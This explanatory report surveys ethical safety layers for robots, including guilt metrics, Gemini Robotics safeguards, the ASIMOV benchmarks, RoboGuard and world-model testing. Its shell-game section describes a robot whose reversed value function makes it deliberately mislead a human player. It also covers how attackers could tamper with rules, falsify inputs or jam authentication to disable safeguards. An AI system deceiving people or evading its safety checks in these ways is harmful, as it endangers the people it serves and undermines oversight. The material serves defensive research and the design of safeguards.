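A check on individual actions can miss a pattern of small violations. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a layer that measures how far a robot departs from its norms and adds up the departures over time. Each norm has a function that is negative when the robot violates it, and more negative for a worse violation. The deviation at any moment is the weighted sum of the violations. The accumulated total, which they call "mechanical guilt", is:

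G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

Here D is the deviation at each step, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

The layer also corrects actions. It looks for an action close to the one the controller proposed but with a smaller deviation, by minimising:

(change to the action)² + η × deviation

The number η sets the strength of the correction, and a weak correction can leave the norm broken. Suppose a norm limits a robot to 0.5 metres a second in a sickroom, and the controller proposes 1 metre a second. With η at 0.6, the layer reduces the speed to 0.7, which is still over the limit. With η at 1 or more, it reduces the speed to 0.5.

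This version of the correction considers only the current step. Batzorig and colleagues also give a formula for planning several steps ahead, which would better fit their aim of judging whole trajectories.

If γ is 0.9, a violation 20 steps into a run adds only 12 per cent as much to the total as the same violation at the start, so an inspector could overlook recent misconduct. Batzorig and colleagues also set a goal for expected guilt to approach zero as a run gets longer. Only a robot that never violates a norm could meet that goal, because deviations are never negative and the total can therefore never fall.

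They tested the method in small simulations, including one in which four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Over 200 episodes, they measured how often two agents came too close:

| Norms in use | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Added norms for pairs of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
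| Added norm for the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Most of the improvement came from norms about how two agents behave towards each other. A building with several robots may therefore need norms that cover their interactions, even if each robot has its own ethical layer. Batzorig and colleagues say their next priority is to run tests on physical robots and comparisons with ethical governors and shielding.

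### The bedroom and the hall

None of these studies tested the laundry case, but their designs indicate how each system would probably handle it.

| Method | Likely route | Who supplies the values | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Bedroom, because harm is equal and the task breaks the tie | Engineers who set the severities and priorities | Physical robots |
| Normative supervisor | Hall, if a norm covers promises | Lawmakers, institutions or the resident | Pac-Man |
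| GenEth | Hall, if the ethicists' verdicts favour keeping such promises | Ethicists | Simulated NAO robots |
| Risk distribution | Bedroom, because risk is equal and travel time breaks the tie | The public or regulators, through the weights and risk limit | Simulated traffic |
| GRACE | Hall, if its reasons include promises | The Moral Advisor | Proof-of-concept programs |
| Neuro-symbolic governor | Bedroom if it approves the task; otherwise the arm moves to a safe pose | People who labelled the training examples | Written task descriptions |
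| Mechanical Conscience | Depends on the strength of the correction | Whoever writes and weights the norms | Small simulations |

Like outcome scoring, risk distribution fails here because it accounts only for physical harm. The neuro-symbolic governor could take the promise into account only if the task description mentioned it. Mechanical Conscience makes the smallest correction it can at each step, so it might stop the robot at the bedroom door without finding the route along the hall.

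The methods that keep the promise can fail if the woman calls for help from the bedroom. Unless someone has written an exception for emergencies, the normative supervisor will keep the robot out. Its "least bad" step does not help because it runs only when every action breaks a norm, and staying in the hall breaks none. Outcome scoring handles this case better if the simulation detects the danger to her.

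Outcome scoring is the better choice for physical dangers that a simulation can predict. Rules work well where people have already agreed on norms, such as traffic law or a care home's privacy policy, and may want to change them later. Learning from verdicts makes sense when experts agree about cases but can't state a general rule, as long as the robot can measure the features the experts relied on. Risk distribution suits traffic and other settings where every option puts several people at some risk.

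GRACE could be useful where people expect to refine the reasons over time, but it needs rules for emergencies from the start. The neuro-symbolic governor's error rates are too high for it to be the only check, though it could flag doubtful tasks for a person to review. Mechanical Conscience is most promising as a way to monitor small, repeated violations.

A home robot could combine outcome scoring with rules. It would first reject any action that leaves someone in serious danger when a safer one is available, then apply the rules about promises and privacy, and finally choose the fastest remaining route. It would take the hall with the laundry unless the woman called for help, in which case it would enter the bedroom. The first step needs a threshold for serious danger, like the one in Bremner and colleagues' module, so that a tiny difference in risk between the two routes cannot override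 the promise.

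## Checking robots that run on language and vision models

The laundry robot had one task and two routes, but developers now want home robots to carry out any spoken request. They build these robots on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on text, images and video. A vision-language model can answer questions about a camera image and plan the steps of a task. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into movements.

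The 2014 consequence engine compared 30 destinations. In a kitchen with 20 loose objects and 10 places to put them, a robot has 200 ways to move one object and 320 billion ways to make five moves in a row. If each move takes ten seconds and the simulator runs at 600 times real time, as the e-puck's did, simulating every sequence would take more than 800 years. A language model therefore has to generate a few sensible plans for the ethical layer to compare. The layer can choose only from those plans, so it can't choose a safe one if the model never generates one.

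Distance is also a poor measure of many household dangers. The Bristol formulas score how far people are from a hazard whose position is already stored in the robot. A bottle of bleach on the bread shelf may be far from everyone, so a distance score would rate it as safe until someone went to get bread. To detect the problem, the software has to recognise the bottle and take into account that bleach is poisonous and that people eat bread.

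*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list, such as keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) calls this "decision safety" and distinguishes it from "action safety", which covers physical limits, and "human-centered safety", which covers people's intentions and expectations. It argues for separate layers that monitor the robot and intervene, because neither advance verification nor a single learned controller can cover open-ended tasks.

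### The layers in Gemini Robotics

The main documented example of layered checking is Google DeepMind's work on robots, which began with a short list of rules. OODA Loop's *Google wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’ to make sure its new AI droids* (2024) describes AutoRT, a system that collected training data with 53 robots in four office buildings. The language model's prompt included a "Robot Constitution" that instructed it to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a person could switch them off. These rules suited data collection, but they would rule out much kitchen work, which often requires knives and electrical appliances.

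In Google DeepMind's later robots, a reasoning model handles conversation with people, plans the steps of a task and calls a separate action model to carry out each step (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The reasoning model can withhold a call, so it can act as a check between tasks and movements, the same place Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer.

Physical safeguards sit below this semantic check. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) mentions low-level systems for collision avoidance, which the robot can trigger when needed. Operational measures, such as following industrial safety standards, govern how people set up and use the robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let an accident through only when the holes line up.

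In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that the reasoning model can detect nearby people and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu add that a humanoid robot resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results. Google DeepMind warned that an earlier version of the feature was not a guaranteed safety-rated system, so anyone who installs such a robot needs another way to stop it.

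The ambition for these robots goes well beyond their permitted use. In the November 2026 essay *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady imagine a care home in 2036 where robots predict the outcomes of several plans and choose the safest, much as a consequence engine does. Brady was also on the Gemini Robotics 2 team. But in the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

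Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99 per cent reliability makes 100 mistakes a day. If a semantic check stopped 90 per cent of these mistakes and a physical limit stopped 90 per cent of the rest, one a day would still get through. This estimate assumes the two layers fail independently, which they may not if they use the same camera.

Robocurve, a company that tests AI-controlled robots, found that they exceeded its risk limit in 27 per cent of tests. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, the figure rose to 88 per cent when the testers blurred the camera images. A dirty lens could therefore weaken the planner, the semantic check and the detection of people at once. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being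 right", such as protected zones around people. That description covers a separate sensor that shuts off the motors, but not a second question to the same model.

Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, also steers around hazards while it works. NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that this raised safe task completion by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people in Google's own evaluations. The improvement is hard to judge without the starting rate, and the percentages could be relative increases or rises in percentage points. If the robot had previously completed half its tasks near people safely, the new rate would be about 72 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

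### Making questions from photographs and injuries

Engineers can't put a real child beside a moving robot arm to find out whether the software notices. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generated the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They made the image questions in stages:

1. They took a frame from a video of robots or people doing everyday tasks.
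2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child.
3. An image generator made the change.
4. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new image, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each.
5. People voted on whether the instructions in part of the test set were desirable.

The contexts matter because the same act can be right for one robot and wrong for another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

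Models could often answer the generated questions from the text alone, so the researchers added 159 questions by hand that require looking at the image, such as whether to place a finger under an object. They made another set from US hospital records, using a language model to turn 338,265 injury cases from 2023 into scenarios. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard.

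The full collection has almost 3 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them. All the labels are in the test set, where they matter most. They record whether people considered an instruction desirable. This is a broader question than whether it would cause an injury, and people can disagree about the answer.

### Writing and amending a constitution

When the model invented a dangerous scene, it also wrote a rule to prevent the danger, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Sermanet and colleagues combined these rules into robot constitutions, lists of instructions placed at the start of a model's prompt. Their most effective method went through the rules one at a time, adding a rule only if it caused no ethical conflict and the constitution didn't already cover it.

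A rule that works in one scene can fail in another. Asimov's first law, read literally, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, because the cut injures the patient. The researchers had a language model generate a case in which a rule failed, amend the rule to handle that case, and repeat the process until it found no more failures. Unlike GRACE, this method looks for failures before anybody can get hurt, though it can find only those a language model generates.

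Amending one generated constitution raised the model's agreement with people's verdicts from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than with a human-written constitution or none. The model still disagreed with people about nearly one instruction in six. That figure combines dangerous instructions it approved with harmless ones it rejected, and these errors have very different consequences.

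Amending rules also tends to make them longer and more general. For the robot surgeon, the ban on injury became a duty to minimise harm. This allows the robot to perform surgery, but doesn't specify whether one person's fall outweighs three people's bruises. That judgement is left to the model, whereas a weighted sum or priority ordering at least shows what the programmers chose.

Written rules are useful because people can read and change them. A factory might require a robot to freeze when someone approaches, while a hospital might need it to keep working near patients. Sermanet and colleagues also had the model give a reason for each verdict, cite the relevant rule and suggest a correction. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the model rejected the instruction as a fire hazard and suggested turning the stove off first. Such explanations help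 reviewers, but they are generated text and may not reflect what determined the verdict.

The researchers also proposed a "safety brain", a protected module that would check every instruction from the main model before it reached the robot's body. It would work like Arkin's ethical governor, but with a constitution instead of rules in formal logic. They did not build the full system.

### The gap between answering and acting

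*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 text scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with limits on what a robot can do. Five people answered the questions about each text scenario and video, and the researchers dropped cases where their answers differed too much. The tests covered the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

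| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of the three models above |
| Judge whether the danger is severe | 88.7% correct, same average |
| Predict how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Predict how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | Violations in 38.6% of cases for the best model |

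The models were good at recognising a dangerous situation but worse at predicting how an action would change it, which is the main function of a consequence engine. The action scores may also hide serious mistakes. The proposed action increased the risk in only 41 of the 319 scenarios, so a model could misjudge all 41 and still score 87 per cent.

The images tested whether a model could apply a robot's limits. For example, a model might have to point to everything the robot can lift, given a prompt stating that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that heavier objects need both arms. Models most often made mistakes about the gripper's shape and type. A model with this weakness might correctly identify a pan as hot and heavy but fail to predict that the robot would drop it.

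Jindal and colleagues used only 200 examples to train a robotics model to list the objects in an image, mark whether each one met the limit, and then answer. The model then had the lowest violation rate of any tested, and its reasoning was half as long. Its pointing accuracy did not change significantly, so it had not simply learned to avoid pointing at useful objects. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

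Timing is another problem. In the video test, the task was to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of videos, and its average error was 0.75 seconds. A walking person covers about a metre in that time. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in a different test, where the task was to find the moment when something happens in a video. A robot pouring coffee at 50 millilitres a second would pour almost 50 millilitres too much if it stopped that late.

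All of these tests evaluate answers, but a robot can answer correctly and still do the wrong thing. The low-cost arm described earlier attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* reports that in Robocurve's physical tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, refused one dangerous task on safety grounds but carried out two others.

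Training on the benchmark could widen this gap. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google trained its first robot reasoning model on ASIMOV questions. The test questions were separate, but a model can get better at answering such questions without making the robot arm it controls safer.

Google's newer ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark comes closer to testing behaviour. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model, judges whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because passing it does not certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site. For example, a robot whose model passes the test could still have a faulty brake.

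### Turning general rules into limits on a plan

A constitution relies on a language model to interpret the rules each time. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write the constraints but a formal method to enforce them. This model, called the root-of-trust model, is separate from the robot's planner. It combines general safety rules with information about the robot's surroundings to produce constraints for that situation.

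For example, a general rule might forbid storing poisons with food. If the robot's map contains bleach and a bread shelf, the root-of-trust model could write:

□¬place(bleach, bread_shelf)

As in the earlier proofs, □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard uses linear temporal logic, which can also express the order of events. A constraint for a robot preparing dinner might be:

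□(touch(chicken) → (¬touch(salad) U wash(gripper)))

Here U means "until". After the robot touches the chicken, it must not touch the salad until it has washed its gripper. Checking each action alone would miss a violation, because touching the salad is harmless if the robot hasn't touched the chicken.

The second stage, control synthesis, compares the planner's proposal with the constraints. If they conflict, it searches for a plan that satisfies every constraint and stays as close as possible to what the user asked for. If the robot planned to put the bread and then the bleach on the same shelf, control synthesis could keep the first step and drop the second. An earlier system, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also used temporal logic to enforce constraints that people stated in ordinary language. RoboGuard mainly adds a way to work out specific constraints from general rules.

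In adversarial tests that included simulations and a real robot, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, without reducing the robot's performance on safe plans. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, a robot would still carry out one in 40 unsafe plans.

The formal guarantee covers only the constraints as written. If the root-of-trust model mistakes bleach for washing-up liquid, control synthesis will enforce the wrong constraint. A builder should therefore test the two stages separately. The first test gives the model rooms with known hazards and compares its constraints with a list written by people. The second gives the synthesiser correct constraints and bad plans.

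*LEASH*, from November 2026, describes a guardrail that can attach to almost any robot controlled by a foundation model. Its planner and three checking gates share one safety policy, so they all use the same definition of danger, but none of them accounts for a hazard that the policy omits.

### Learned video models as simulators

The e-puck's simulator could represent only the robots, walls and hole that engineers had programmed into it, so it could not have shown bleach spilling from a bottle. A learned world model predicts what happens next from patterns in its training data, often by generating video from the current scene and the robot's movements. Engineers no longer have to describe every object and how it behaves.

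*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested this approach with a version of Google's video generator, Veo. The researchers edited images of a two-armed robot's table to add hazards, then generated video of what the robot would do. They looked for cases where the instruction was harmless but the robot could carry it out dangerously. They left out obviously dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a semantic check can reject these without a simulation.

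In one case, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was nearby. The generated video showed the gripper touching the hand on its way to the block. The researchers recreated the hazardous scenes with real robots and props and saw the unsafe behaviours the video model had predicted. That comparison started from predicted failures, so it cannot show how many real failures the model would miss. To find out, a builder would also have to recreate scenes in which the model predicted no harm.

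The researchers compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's software on five tasks. They found that the model could predict which versions would perform better. That ranking is enough for a developer choosing between versions, but a consequence engine has to predict whether a particular movement will hurt someone.

Generated video can also look realistic while getting the physics wrong. When Jindal and colleagues used Veo 3 to make the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, they had to discard some that broke physical laws. If a predicted video shows a bottle hanging in the air when it should fall, a consequence engine will approve a plan that drops it.

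The layer also needs a model that can recognise harm in the predicted video. Jindal and colleagues found that models identified risks less accurately in video than in text, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. If a video model showed 90 per cent of real failures and the second model recognised 60 per cent of those, the layer would catch only 54 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the builder still has to measure the two steps together.

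World models were still unreliable in 2026. A forum post from that year, *open questions in physical ai safety*, cites an evaluation by AMI Labs, a company developing world models, which found current ones brittle even though it tested them only in simulation. The Veo study used video prediction to find faults before people used the robot. That is the better use for now because engineers have time to check a suspicious result, whereas a check made just before a robot moves its arm has to give a result immediately.

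### One instruction in the kitchen

Suppose a man puts his shopping on the worktop and asks a robot to put it all in the low cupboard. The bags contain bread, apples and a bottle of bleach. His two-year-old daughter is playing on the floor, below a high shelf. No published test covers this exact case, so the risks below are invented.

The semantic check compares the instruction with the robot's constitution. Bleach should not go beside food or within a toddler's reach, so the guardrail adds a constraint against storing it in the low cupboard. The planner then generates three alternatives that satisfy this constraint, and a world model predicts the outcome of each.

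| Plan | Predicted chance of hurting the child | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the bleach over her to the high shelf now | 3 in 100 | Rejected as too dangerous |
| Put the food away, then lift the bleach once she has moved | 2 in 1,000 | Chosen |
| Put the food away and leave the bleach on the worktop | 1 in 1,000 | Rejected because the job is unfinished |

The scoring rule puts the child's safety first, but like Bremner and colleagues' module, it has a threshold for what is good enough. Here, that is any risk below 5 in 1,000. The last two plans therefore tie on safety, and the robot chooses the one closer to what the man asked for. It should also tell him that the bleach is on the high shelf, because otherwise he will look in the cupboard.

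The physical limits apply once the arm starts to move. If the girl runs back under the shelf, a sensor that does not depend on the language model should stop the arm while the gripper keeps holding the bottle. Cutting all power could open the gripper and drop the bleach on her.

| Error | Stage that could catch it |
|---|---|
| The first plan puts the bleach beside the bread | Semantic check |
| The arm's path passes over the child | Prediction |
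| A safe plan is available, but another finishes sooner | Scoring, if safety comes first |
| The child returns while the arm is moving | Physical limit |
| The bottle slips from the gripper | Prediction, if the world model represents the grip accurately |

The last error is realistic. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives a success rate of 68.4 per cent for a humanoid robot picking objects up from a table. A semantic check can approve a sensible plan that the hand then fumbles. Limits on speed and force would not prevent the drop either, and a very low limit on grip force could make it more likely.

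Every stage would miss bleach that someone had poured into an old lemonade bottle. The semantic check would classify it as a drink and allow it in the low cupboard, the world model would predict a bottle standing safely beside the bread, and the scoring rule would rate the action as safe. The arm would stay well within its physical limits as it put the bottle there. The robot could reduce this risk by asking about every opened bottle, but in most kitchens it would have to ask very often.

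## Protecting the layer from misuse and assigning responsibility

Whoever poured bleach into the lemonade bottle misled the robot by accident, but people can also mislead an ethical layer deliberately or change the rule it applies. In a 2014 BBC interview, Justin Webb asked Alan Winfield whether someone who can make an ethical robot can also make an unethical one. Vanderelst and Winfield answered with an experiment in which changing one line of code made an ethical robot unethical.

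### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on where it is. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player with a robot assistant, Walter, that can see through the cups. Walter points to the right cup and stops her if she is about to pick a wrong one.

In the laboratory version, two marked spots on the floor served as buttons. One NAO robot played the part of the human player and another was the assistant. At the start of each trial, the assistant received the location of the correct button, and the player set off towards one of the two. About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer compared five candidate actions:

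- do nothing
- walk to the left button
- walk to the right button
- point to the left button
- point to the right button

The layer inferred from the player's direction of movement which button she was approaching, and assumed she would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then used the sigmoid curve described earlier to score how far each robot would end up from the wrong button.

A single line of code, the value function, turned these scores into a value for each action. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of it:

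| Value of an action | If the player heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's score (helpful) | Assistant does nothing, and she reaches it | Assistant points to the correct button, and she switches |
| The assistant's own score (competitive) | Assistant goes to the correct button and blocks her | Assistant goes to the correct button, and she reaches the wrong one |
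| Minus the player's score (aggressive) | Assistant points to the wrong button, and she switches | Assistant does nothing, and she reaches the wrong one |

Suppose she is walking to the correct button. She will score almost 1 if the assistant does nothing and 0.08 if it points to the wrong button, so the helpful assistant does nothing. Reversing the sign makes these values almost −1 and −0.08, so pointing to the wrong button now scores higher by the same 0.92. This far exceeds the layer's 0.2 margin, so the layer enforces the harmful choice as firmly as it did the helpful one.

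The paper plots three runs for each of the six situations, or 18 in all. The behaviours differ so much that these runs are enough to show that the line of code changes what the robot does. They provide little evidence of how well such a robot would deceive people, because the player was programmed to follow every gesture. A person who had lost twice would probably stop trusting the assistant.

### What one changed line proves

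Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots "inevitably enables" the construction of unethical ones. They argue that prediction can serve any goal, that a short value function is a single point of failure, and that ethical robots may make society less safe overall.

The experiment supports the claim about prediction. All three assistants used the same simulation and the same five candidates, and only their goals differed. Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". Wrongdoers could also get prediction technology without ethical robots, since ordinary navigation software already predicts where pedestrians will walk. But an ethical layer also models what people want and how they respond to advice, and the aggressive assistant exploited both.

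The aggressive assistant also depended on its list of candidate actions, which included pointing to the wrong button. A helpful robot that knows the correct button never needs that action. Without it, the aggressive assistant could still have kept quiet about the player's mistakes, but it could not have lured her away from the correct button unless an attacker had changed the list as well as the value function.

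Winfield argues in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) that because a few lines of code contain the robot's ethical rules, those lines become "a single point of vulnerability". The experiment shows that changing one line can be enough to reverse the robot's behaviour, but nobody tried to break into ethical robots or any others, so it does not show that ethical robots are easier to attack. A short value function is also far easier for a defender to inspect and compare with an approved copy than the millions of numbers in a neural network.

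The information the robot relies on is a weak point too, along with the value function. Suppose an attacker leaves the helpful assistant's code alone but tells it that the wrong button is the correct one. If the player heads for the correct button, the assistant points her to the wrong one, and if she heads for the wrong button, it does nothing. It then behaves exactly like the aggressive assistant. In the example with the hole, an attacker could do the same by moving the hole on the robot's map.

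The claim about overall safety needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose ethical layers in a fleet of 10,000 home robots prevent five serious injuries a year, and an attack on the fleet causes 200 that the attackers could not have caused with ordinary robots. The layers then prevent more injuries than they add if attacks happen less than once every 40 years. If instead the attackers could have caused 190 of those injuries with ordinary robots, the layers add only ten per attack, and they are worthwhile if attacks happen less than once every two years.

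The shell game provides none of these figures. *Machine Ethics*, an overview that covers the Bristol robots, counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, so there was no record of everyday use. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack cars that lack explicit ethics, but argue that turning such cars into weapons is much harder. Cave et al. (*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, 2019) reply that avoiding ethical reasoning will not solve the problem of corruption and that adding it might even make machines more resilient. A fair test would give the same team of security experts two robots, one with the layer and one without, and measure how long they take to make each cause a particular kind of harm.

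Winfield's view changed without new measurements of this sort. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the hazards, and he repeated this in 2016 when announcing the shell-game results. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he was "not so sure" and seriously doubted the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots. His later caution is reasonable when one attack could affect a whole fleet, but it is a judgement about risk rather than an experimental result.

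### Guarding the value function

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a layer could go wrong. A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might change the rules, in the worst case across an entire fleet of driverless cars.

Vanderelst and Winfield's main technical defence against hackers is authentication. The robot contacts a secure server, which confirms that its ethical rules are genuine and issues a cryptographic "ethics ticket" that switches them on. In the 2016 version of their paper, failed authentication disables the whole robot, but in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running without them.

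An attacker could exploit either default by jamming the robots' network connection. Under the 2018 version, this would remove the ethical constraints from a building full of robots, without the attacker stealing any keys. Under the 2016 version, it would stop the robots, which could leave a driverless car stationary in fast traffic. It would be safer to store the rules on the robot with a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. The robot could then check its rules without a network, and return to the last approved copy if the check failed.

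Restricting who can change the rules also helps. Vanderelst and Winfield recommend hard-coding them so that neither users nor support engineers can adjust them. But a care home may have good reason to change its privacy rules, and a programmer may need to correct a bad ranking. Adam Poulsen, in Poulsen and colleagues, suggests a compromise in which a care robot adapts to each person's values within fixed safety limits. For example, a resident could decide how close the robot normally comes to her, but no setting could reverse the sign of her safety score. Changing the limits could require two people, like the two-key permission in Arkin's governor.

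Physical limits on speed and force keep working after an attacker has taken over the layer, as long as separate hardware enforces them, so they would make a hijacked robot arm less dangerous. But they would not have helped the player in the shell game, because the aggressive assistant misled her just by raising its arm.

Logs can reveal an attack but can't stop it. An ethical black box that recorded the value of each action would show the aggressive assistant repeatedly selecting the action with the worst outcome for the player. The robot should send its log to storage that its software can't rewrite, because otherwise the attacker could erase the evidence.

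| Protection | Hacker reverses the value function | Someone gives the robot false information | Manufacturer ships a harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated rules | Stops it unless the hacker has the key | No effect | No effect, because the manufacturer can approve its own rule |
| Restricted write access | Makes it harder | No effect | No effect |
| Independent physical limits | Reduce physical harm but not deception | Same | Help if somebody else sets them |
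| Logs | Reveal it afterwards | Reveal it only when compared with an outside record | Reveal it if outsiders can read them |

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that engineering cannot guarantee a robot's security, because determined hackers may steal the keys. This is true, but laws can't guarantee security either, and technical protection is useful even if some hackers get past it. They also say that no technical step will help against dishonest manufacturers, and here their case is stronger. The manufacturer writes the rules and holds the keys, so someone outside the company needs the power to inspect its robots and penalise it.

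### Who answers for the robot's choice

Vanderelst and Winfield see robots as tools and say the responsibility for making them behave well "must always lie with human beings". In Poulsen and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson agree. They say machines lack the qualities that let us hold humans morally responsible, and they want a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

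This principle rules out blaming the robot, but several people may have contributed to a harm. Suppose a care home's robot fails to stop a resident from falling down the cellar stairs:

| Cause | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The program ranked deliveries above her safety | The developer |
| The care home switched off the layer to speed up deliveries | The care home |
| A hacker reversed the value function | The hacker, and also the developer if the robot accepted unsigned rules |
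| The robot could not detect open doors, though the seller said it could | The seller |

These are moral judgements, and a court would apply its own country's law. They also depend on a record that distinguishes one cause from another.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives an example in which that record is missing. A forklift has an AI system that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Social Europe argues that those who design, manufacture and deploy such technology should be accountable, not workers. This is fair to the driver, who could not inspect or correct the software.

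A person put in charge of a robot is not automatically responsible for its mistakes. Cave et al. point out that people's skills fade when a task is automated, yet they are still left with the most unusual and difficult cases. A supervisor who had not practised for months and had two seconds to overrule a robot had little real control over what it did.

### What standards and laws require

In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Winfield says that explicitly ethical robots, if they ever became practical, should have to pass tougher safety certification than other robots. The main standards and laws concentrate on physical safety, human control and record-keeping, and do not require robots to have an ethical module.

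| Document | Status | Ethical module | Human control | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Voluntary British guide, revised in 2023 | No | Not required | Not required |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary international standard, published in 2022 | No | No | Depends on the level of transparency the maker claims |
| ISO 13482 and ISO 10218 | Voluntary safety standards for personal care and industrial robots | No | People must be able to stop the robot | No record of ethical decisions |
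| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | No | Yes | Partly |
| China's guidelines on intelligent robots | Issued on 30 November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

BS 8611 is a guide to help designers assess ethical risks, so it contains recommendations rather than requirements. According to Winfield, it lists 20 ethical risks and hazards, with advice on reducing them and checking that the designers have dealt with them. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. A log like Bremner and colleagues' ethical black box could help a robot reach a higher level.

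The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, and a table from IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists this date as a correction from 14 January. As adopted in 2023, its Annex III requires protections similar to those discussed above. Makers must protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to that software. It must also be possible to trace which versions of the safety software have been uploaded over the past five years.

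If a safety system's behaviour evolves by itself, the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. A layer with a fixed ranking, like those at Bristol, would probably fall outside this rule. The records are only for showing national authorities that the machine complies, so the annex would give the forklift driver no right to see them.

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for high-risk AI, including data governance and quality management. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A layer meant to stop people falling into holes would fit that definition. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into a section of the Act where most of these duties no longer apply directly. *What the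 Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the aim was to avoid overlap between the Act and machinery law.

The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules. Social Europe objects that makers have no equivalent AI-specific obligations in the meantime. The criticism is fair for training data and bias, but Annex III already deals with tampering and some record-keeping.

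China's guidelines go furthest on human control. The newspaper Global Times reports that, under them, people must be able to pause, adjust or stop a robot, and responsibility must be traceable. Developers of highly autonomous robots must also specify when a person has to confirm an action. A rule on the value function bars developers from having the robot optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This rule limits the goals a robot may pursue but doesn't require it to reason about ethics.

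Human control can conflict with a rescue. A bystander who sees a robot cutting in front of a pedestrian might press the stop button without realising that the pedestrian is about to fall into a hole. Requiring a person to confirm each rescue would delay it as much as waiting for a remote operator, so a developer could require confirmation only for changes to the ranking. The stop button would still have to work, so the log should record who pressed it and when.

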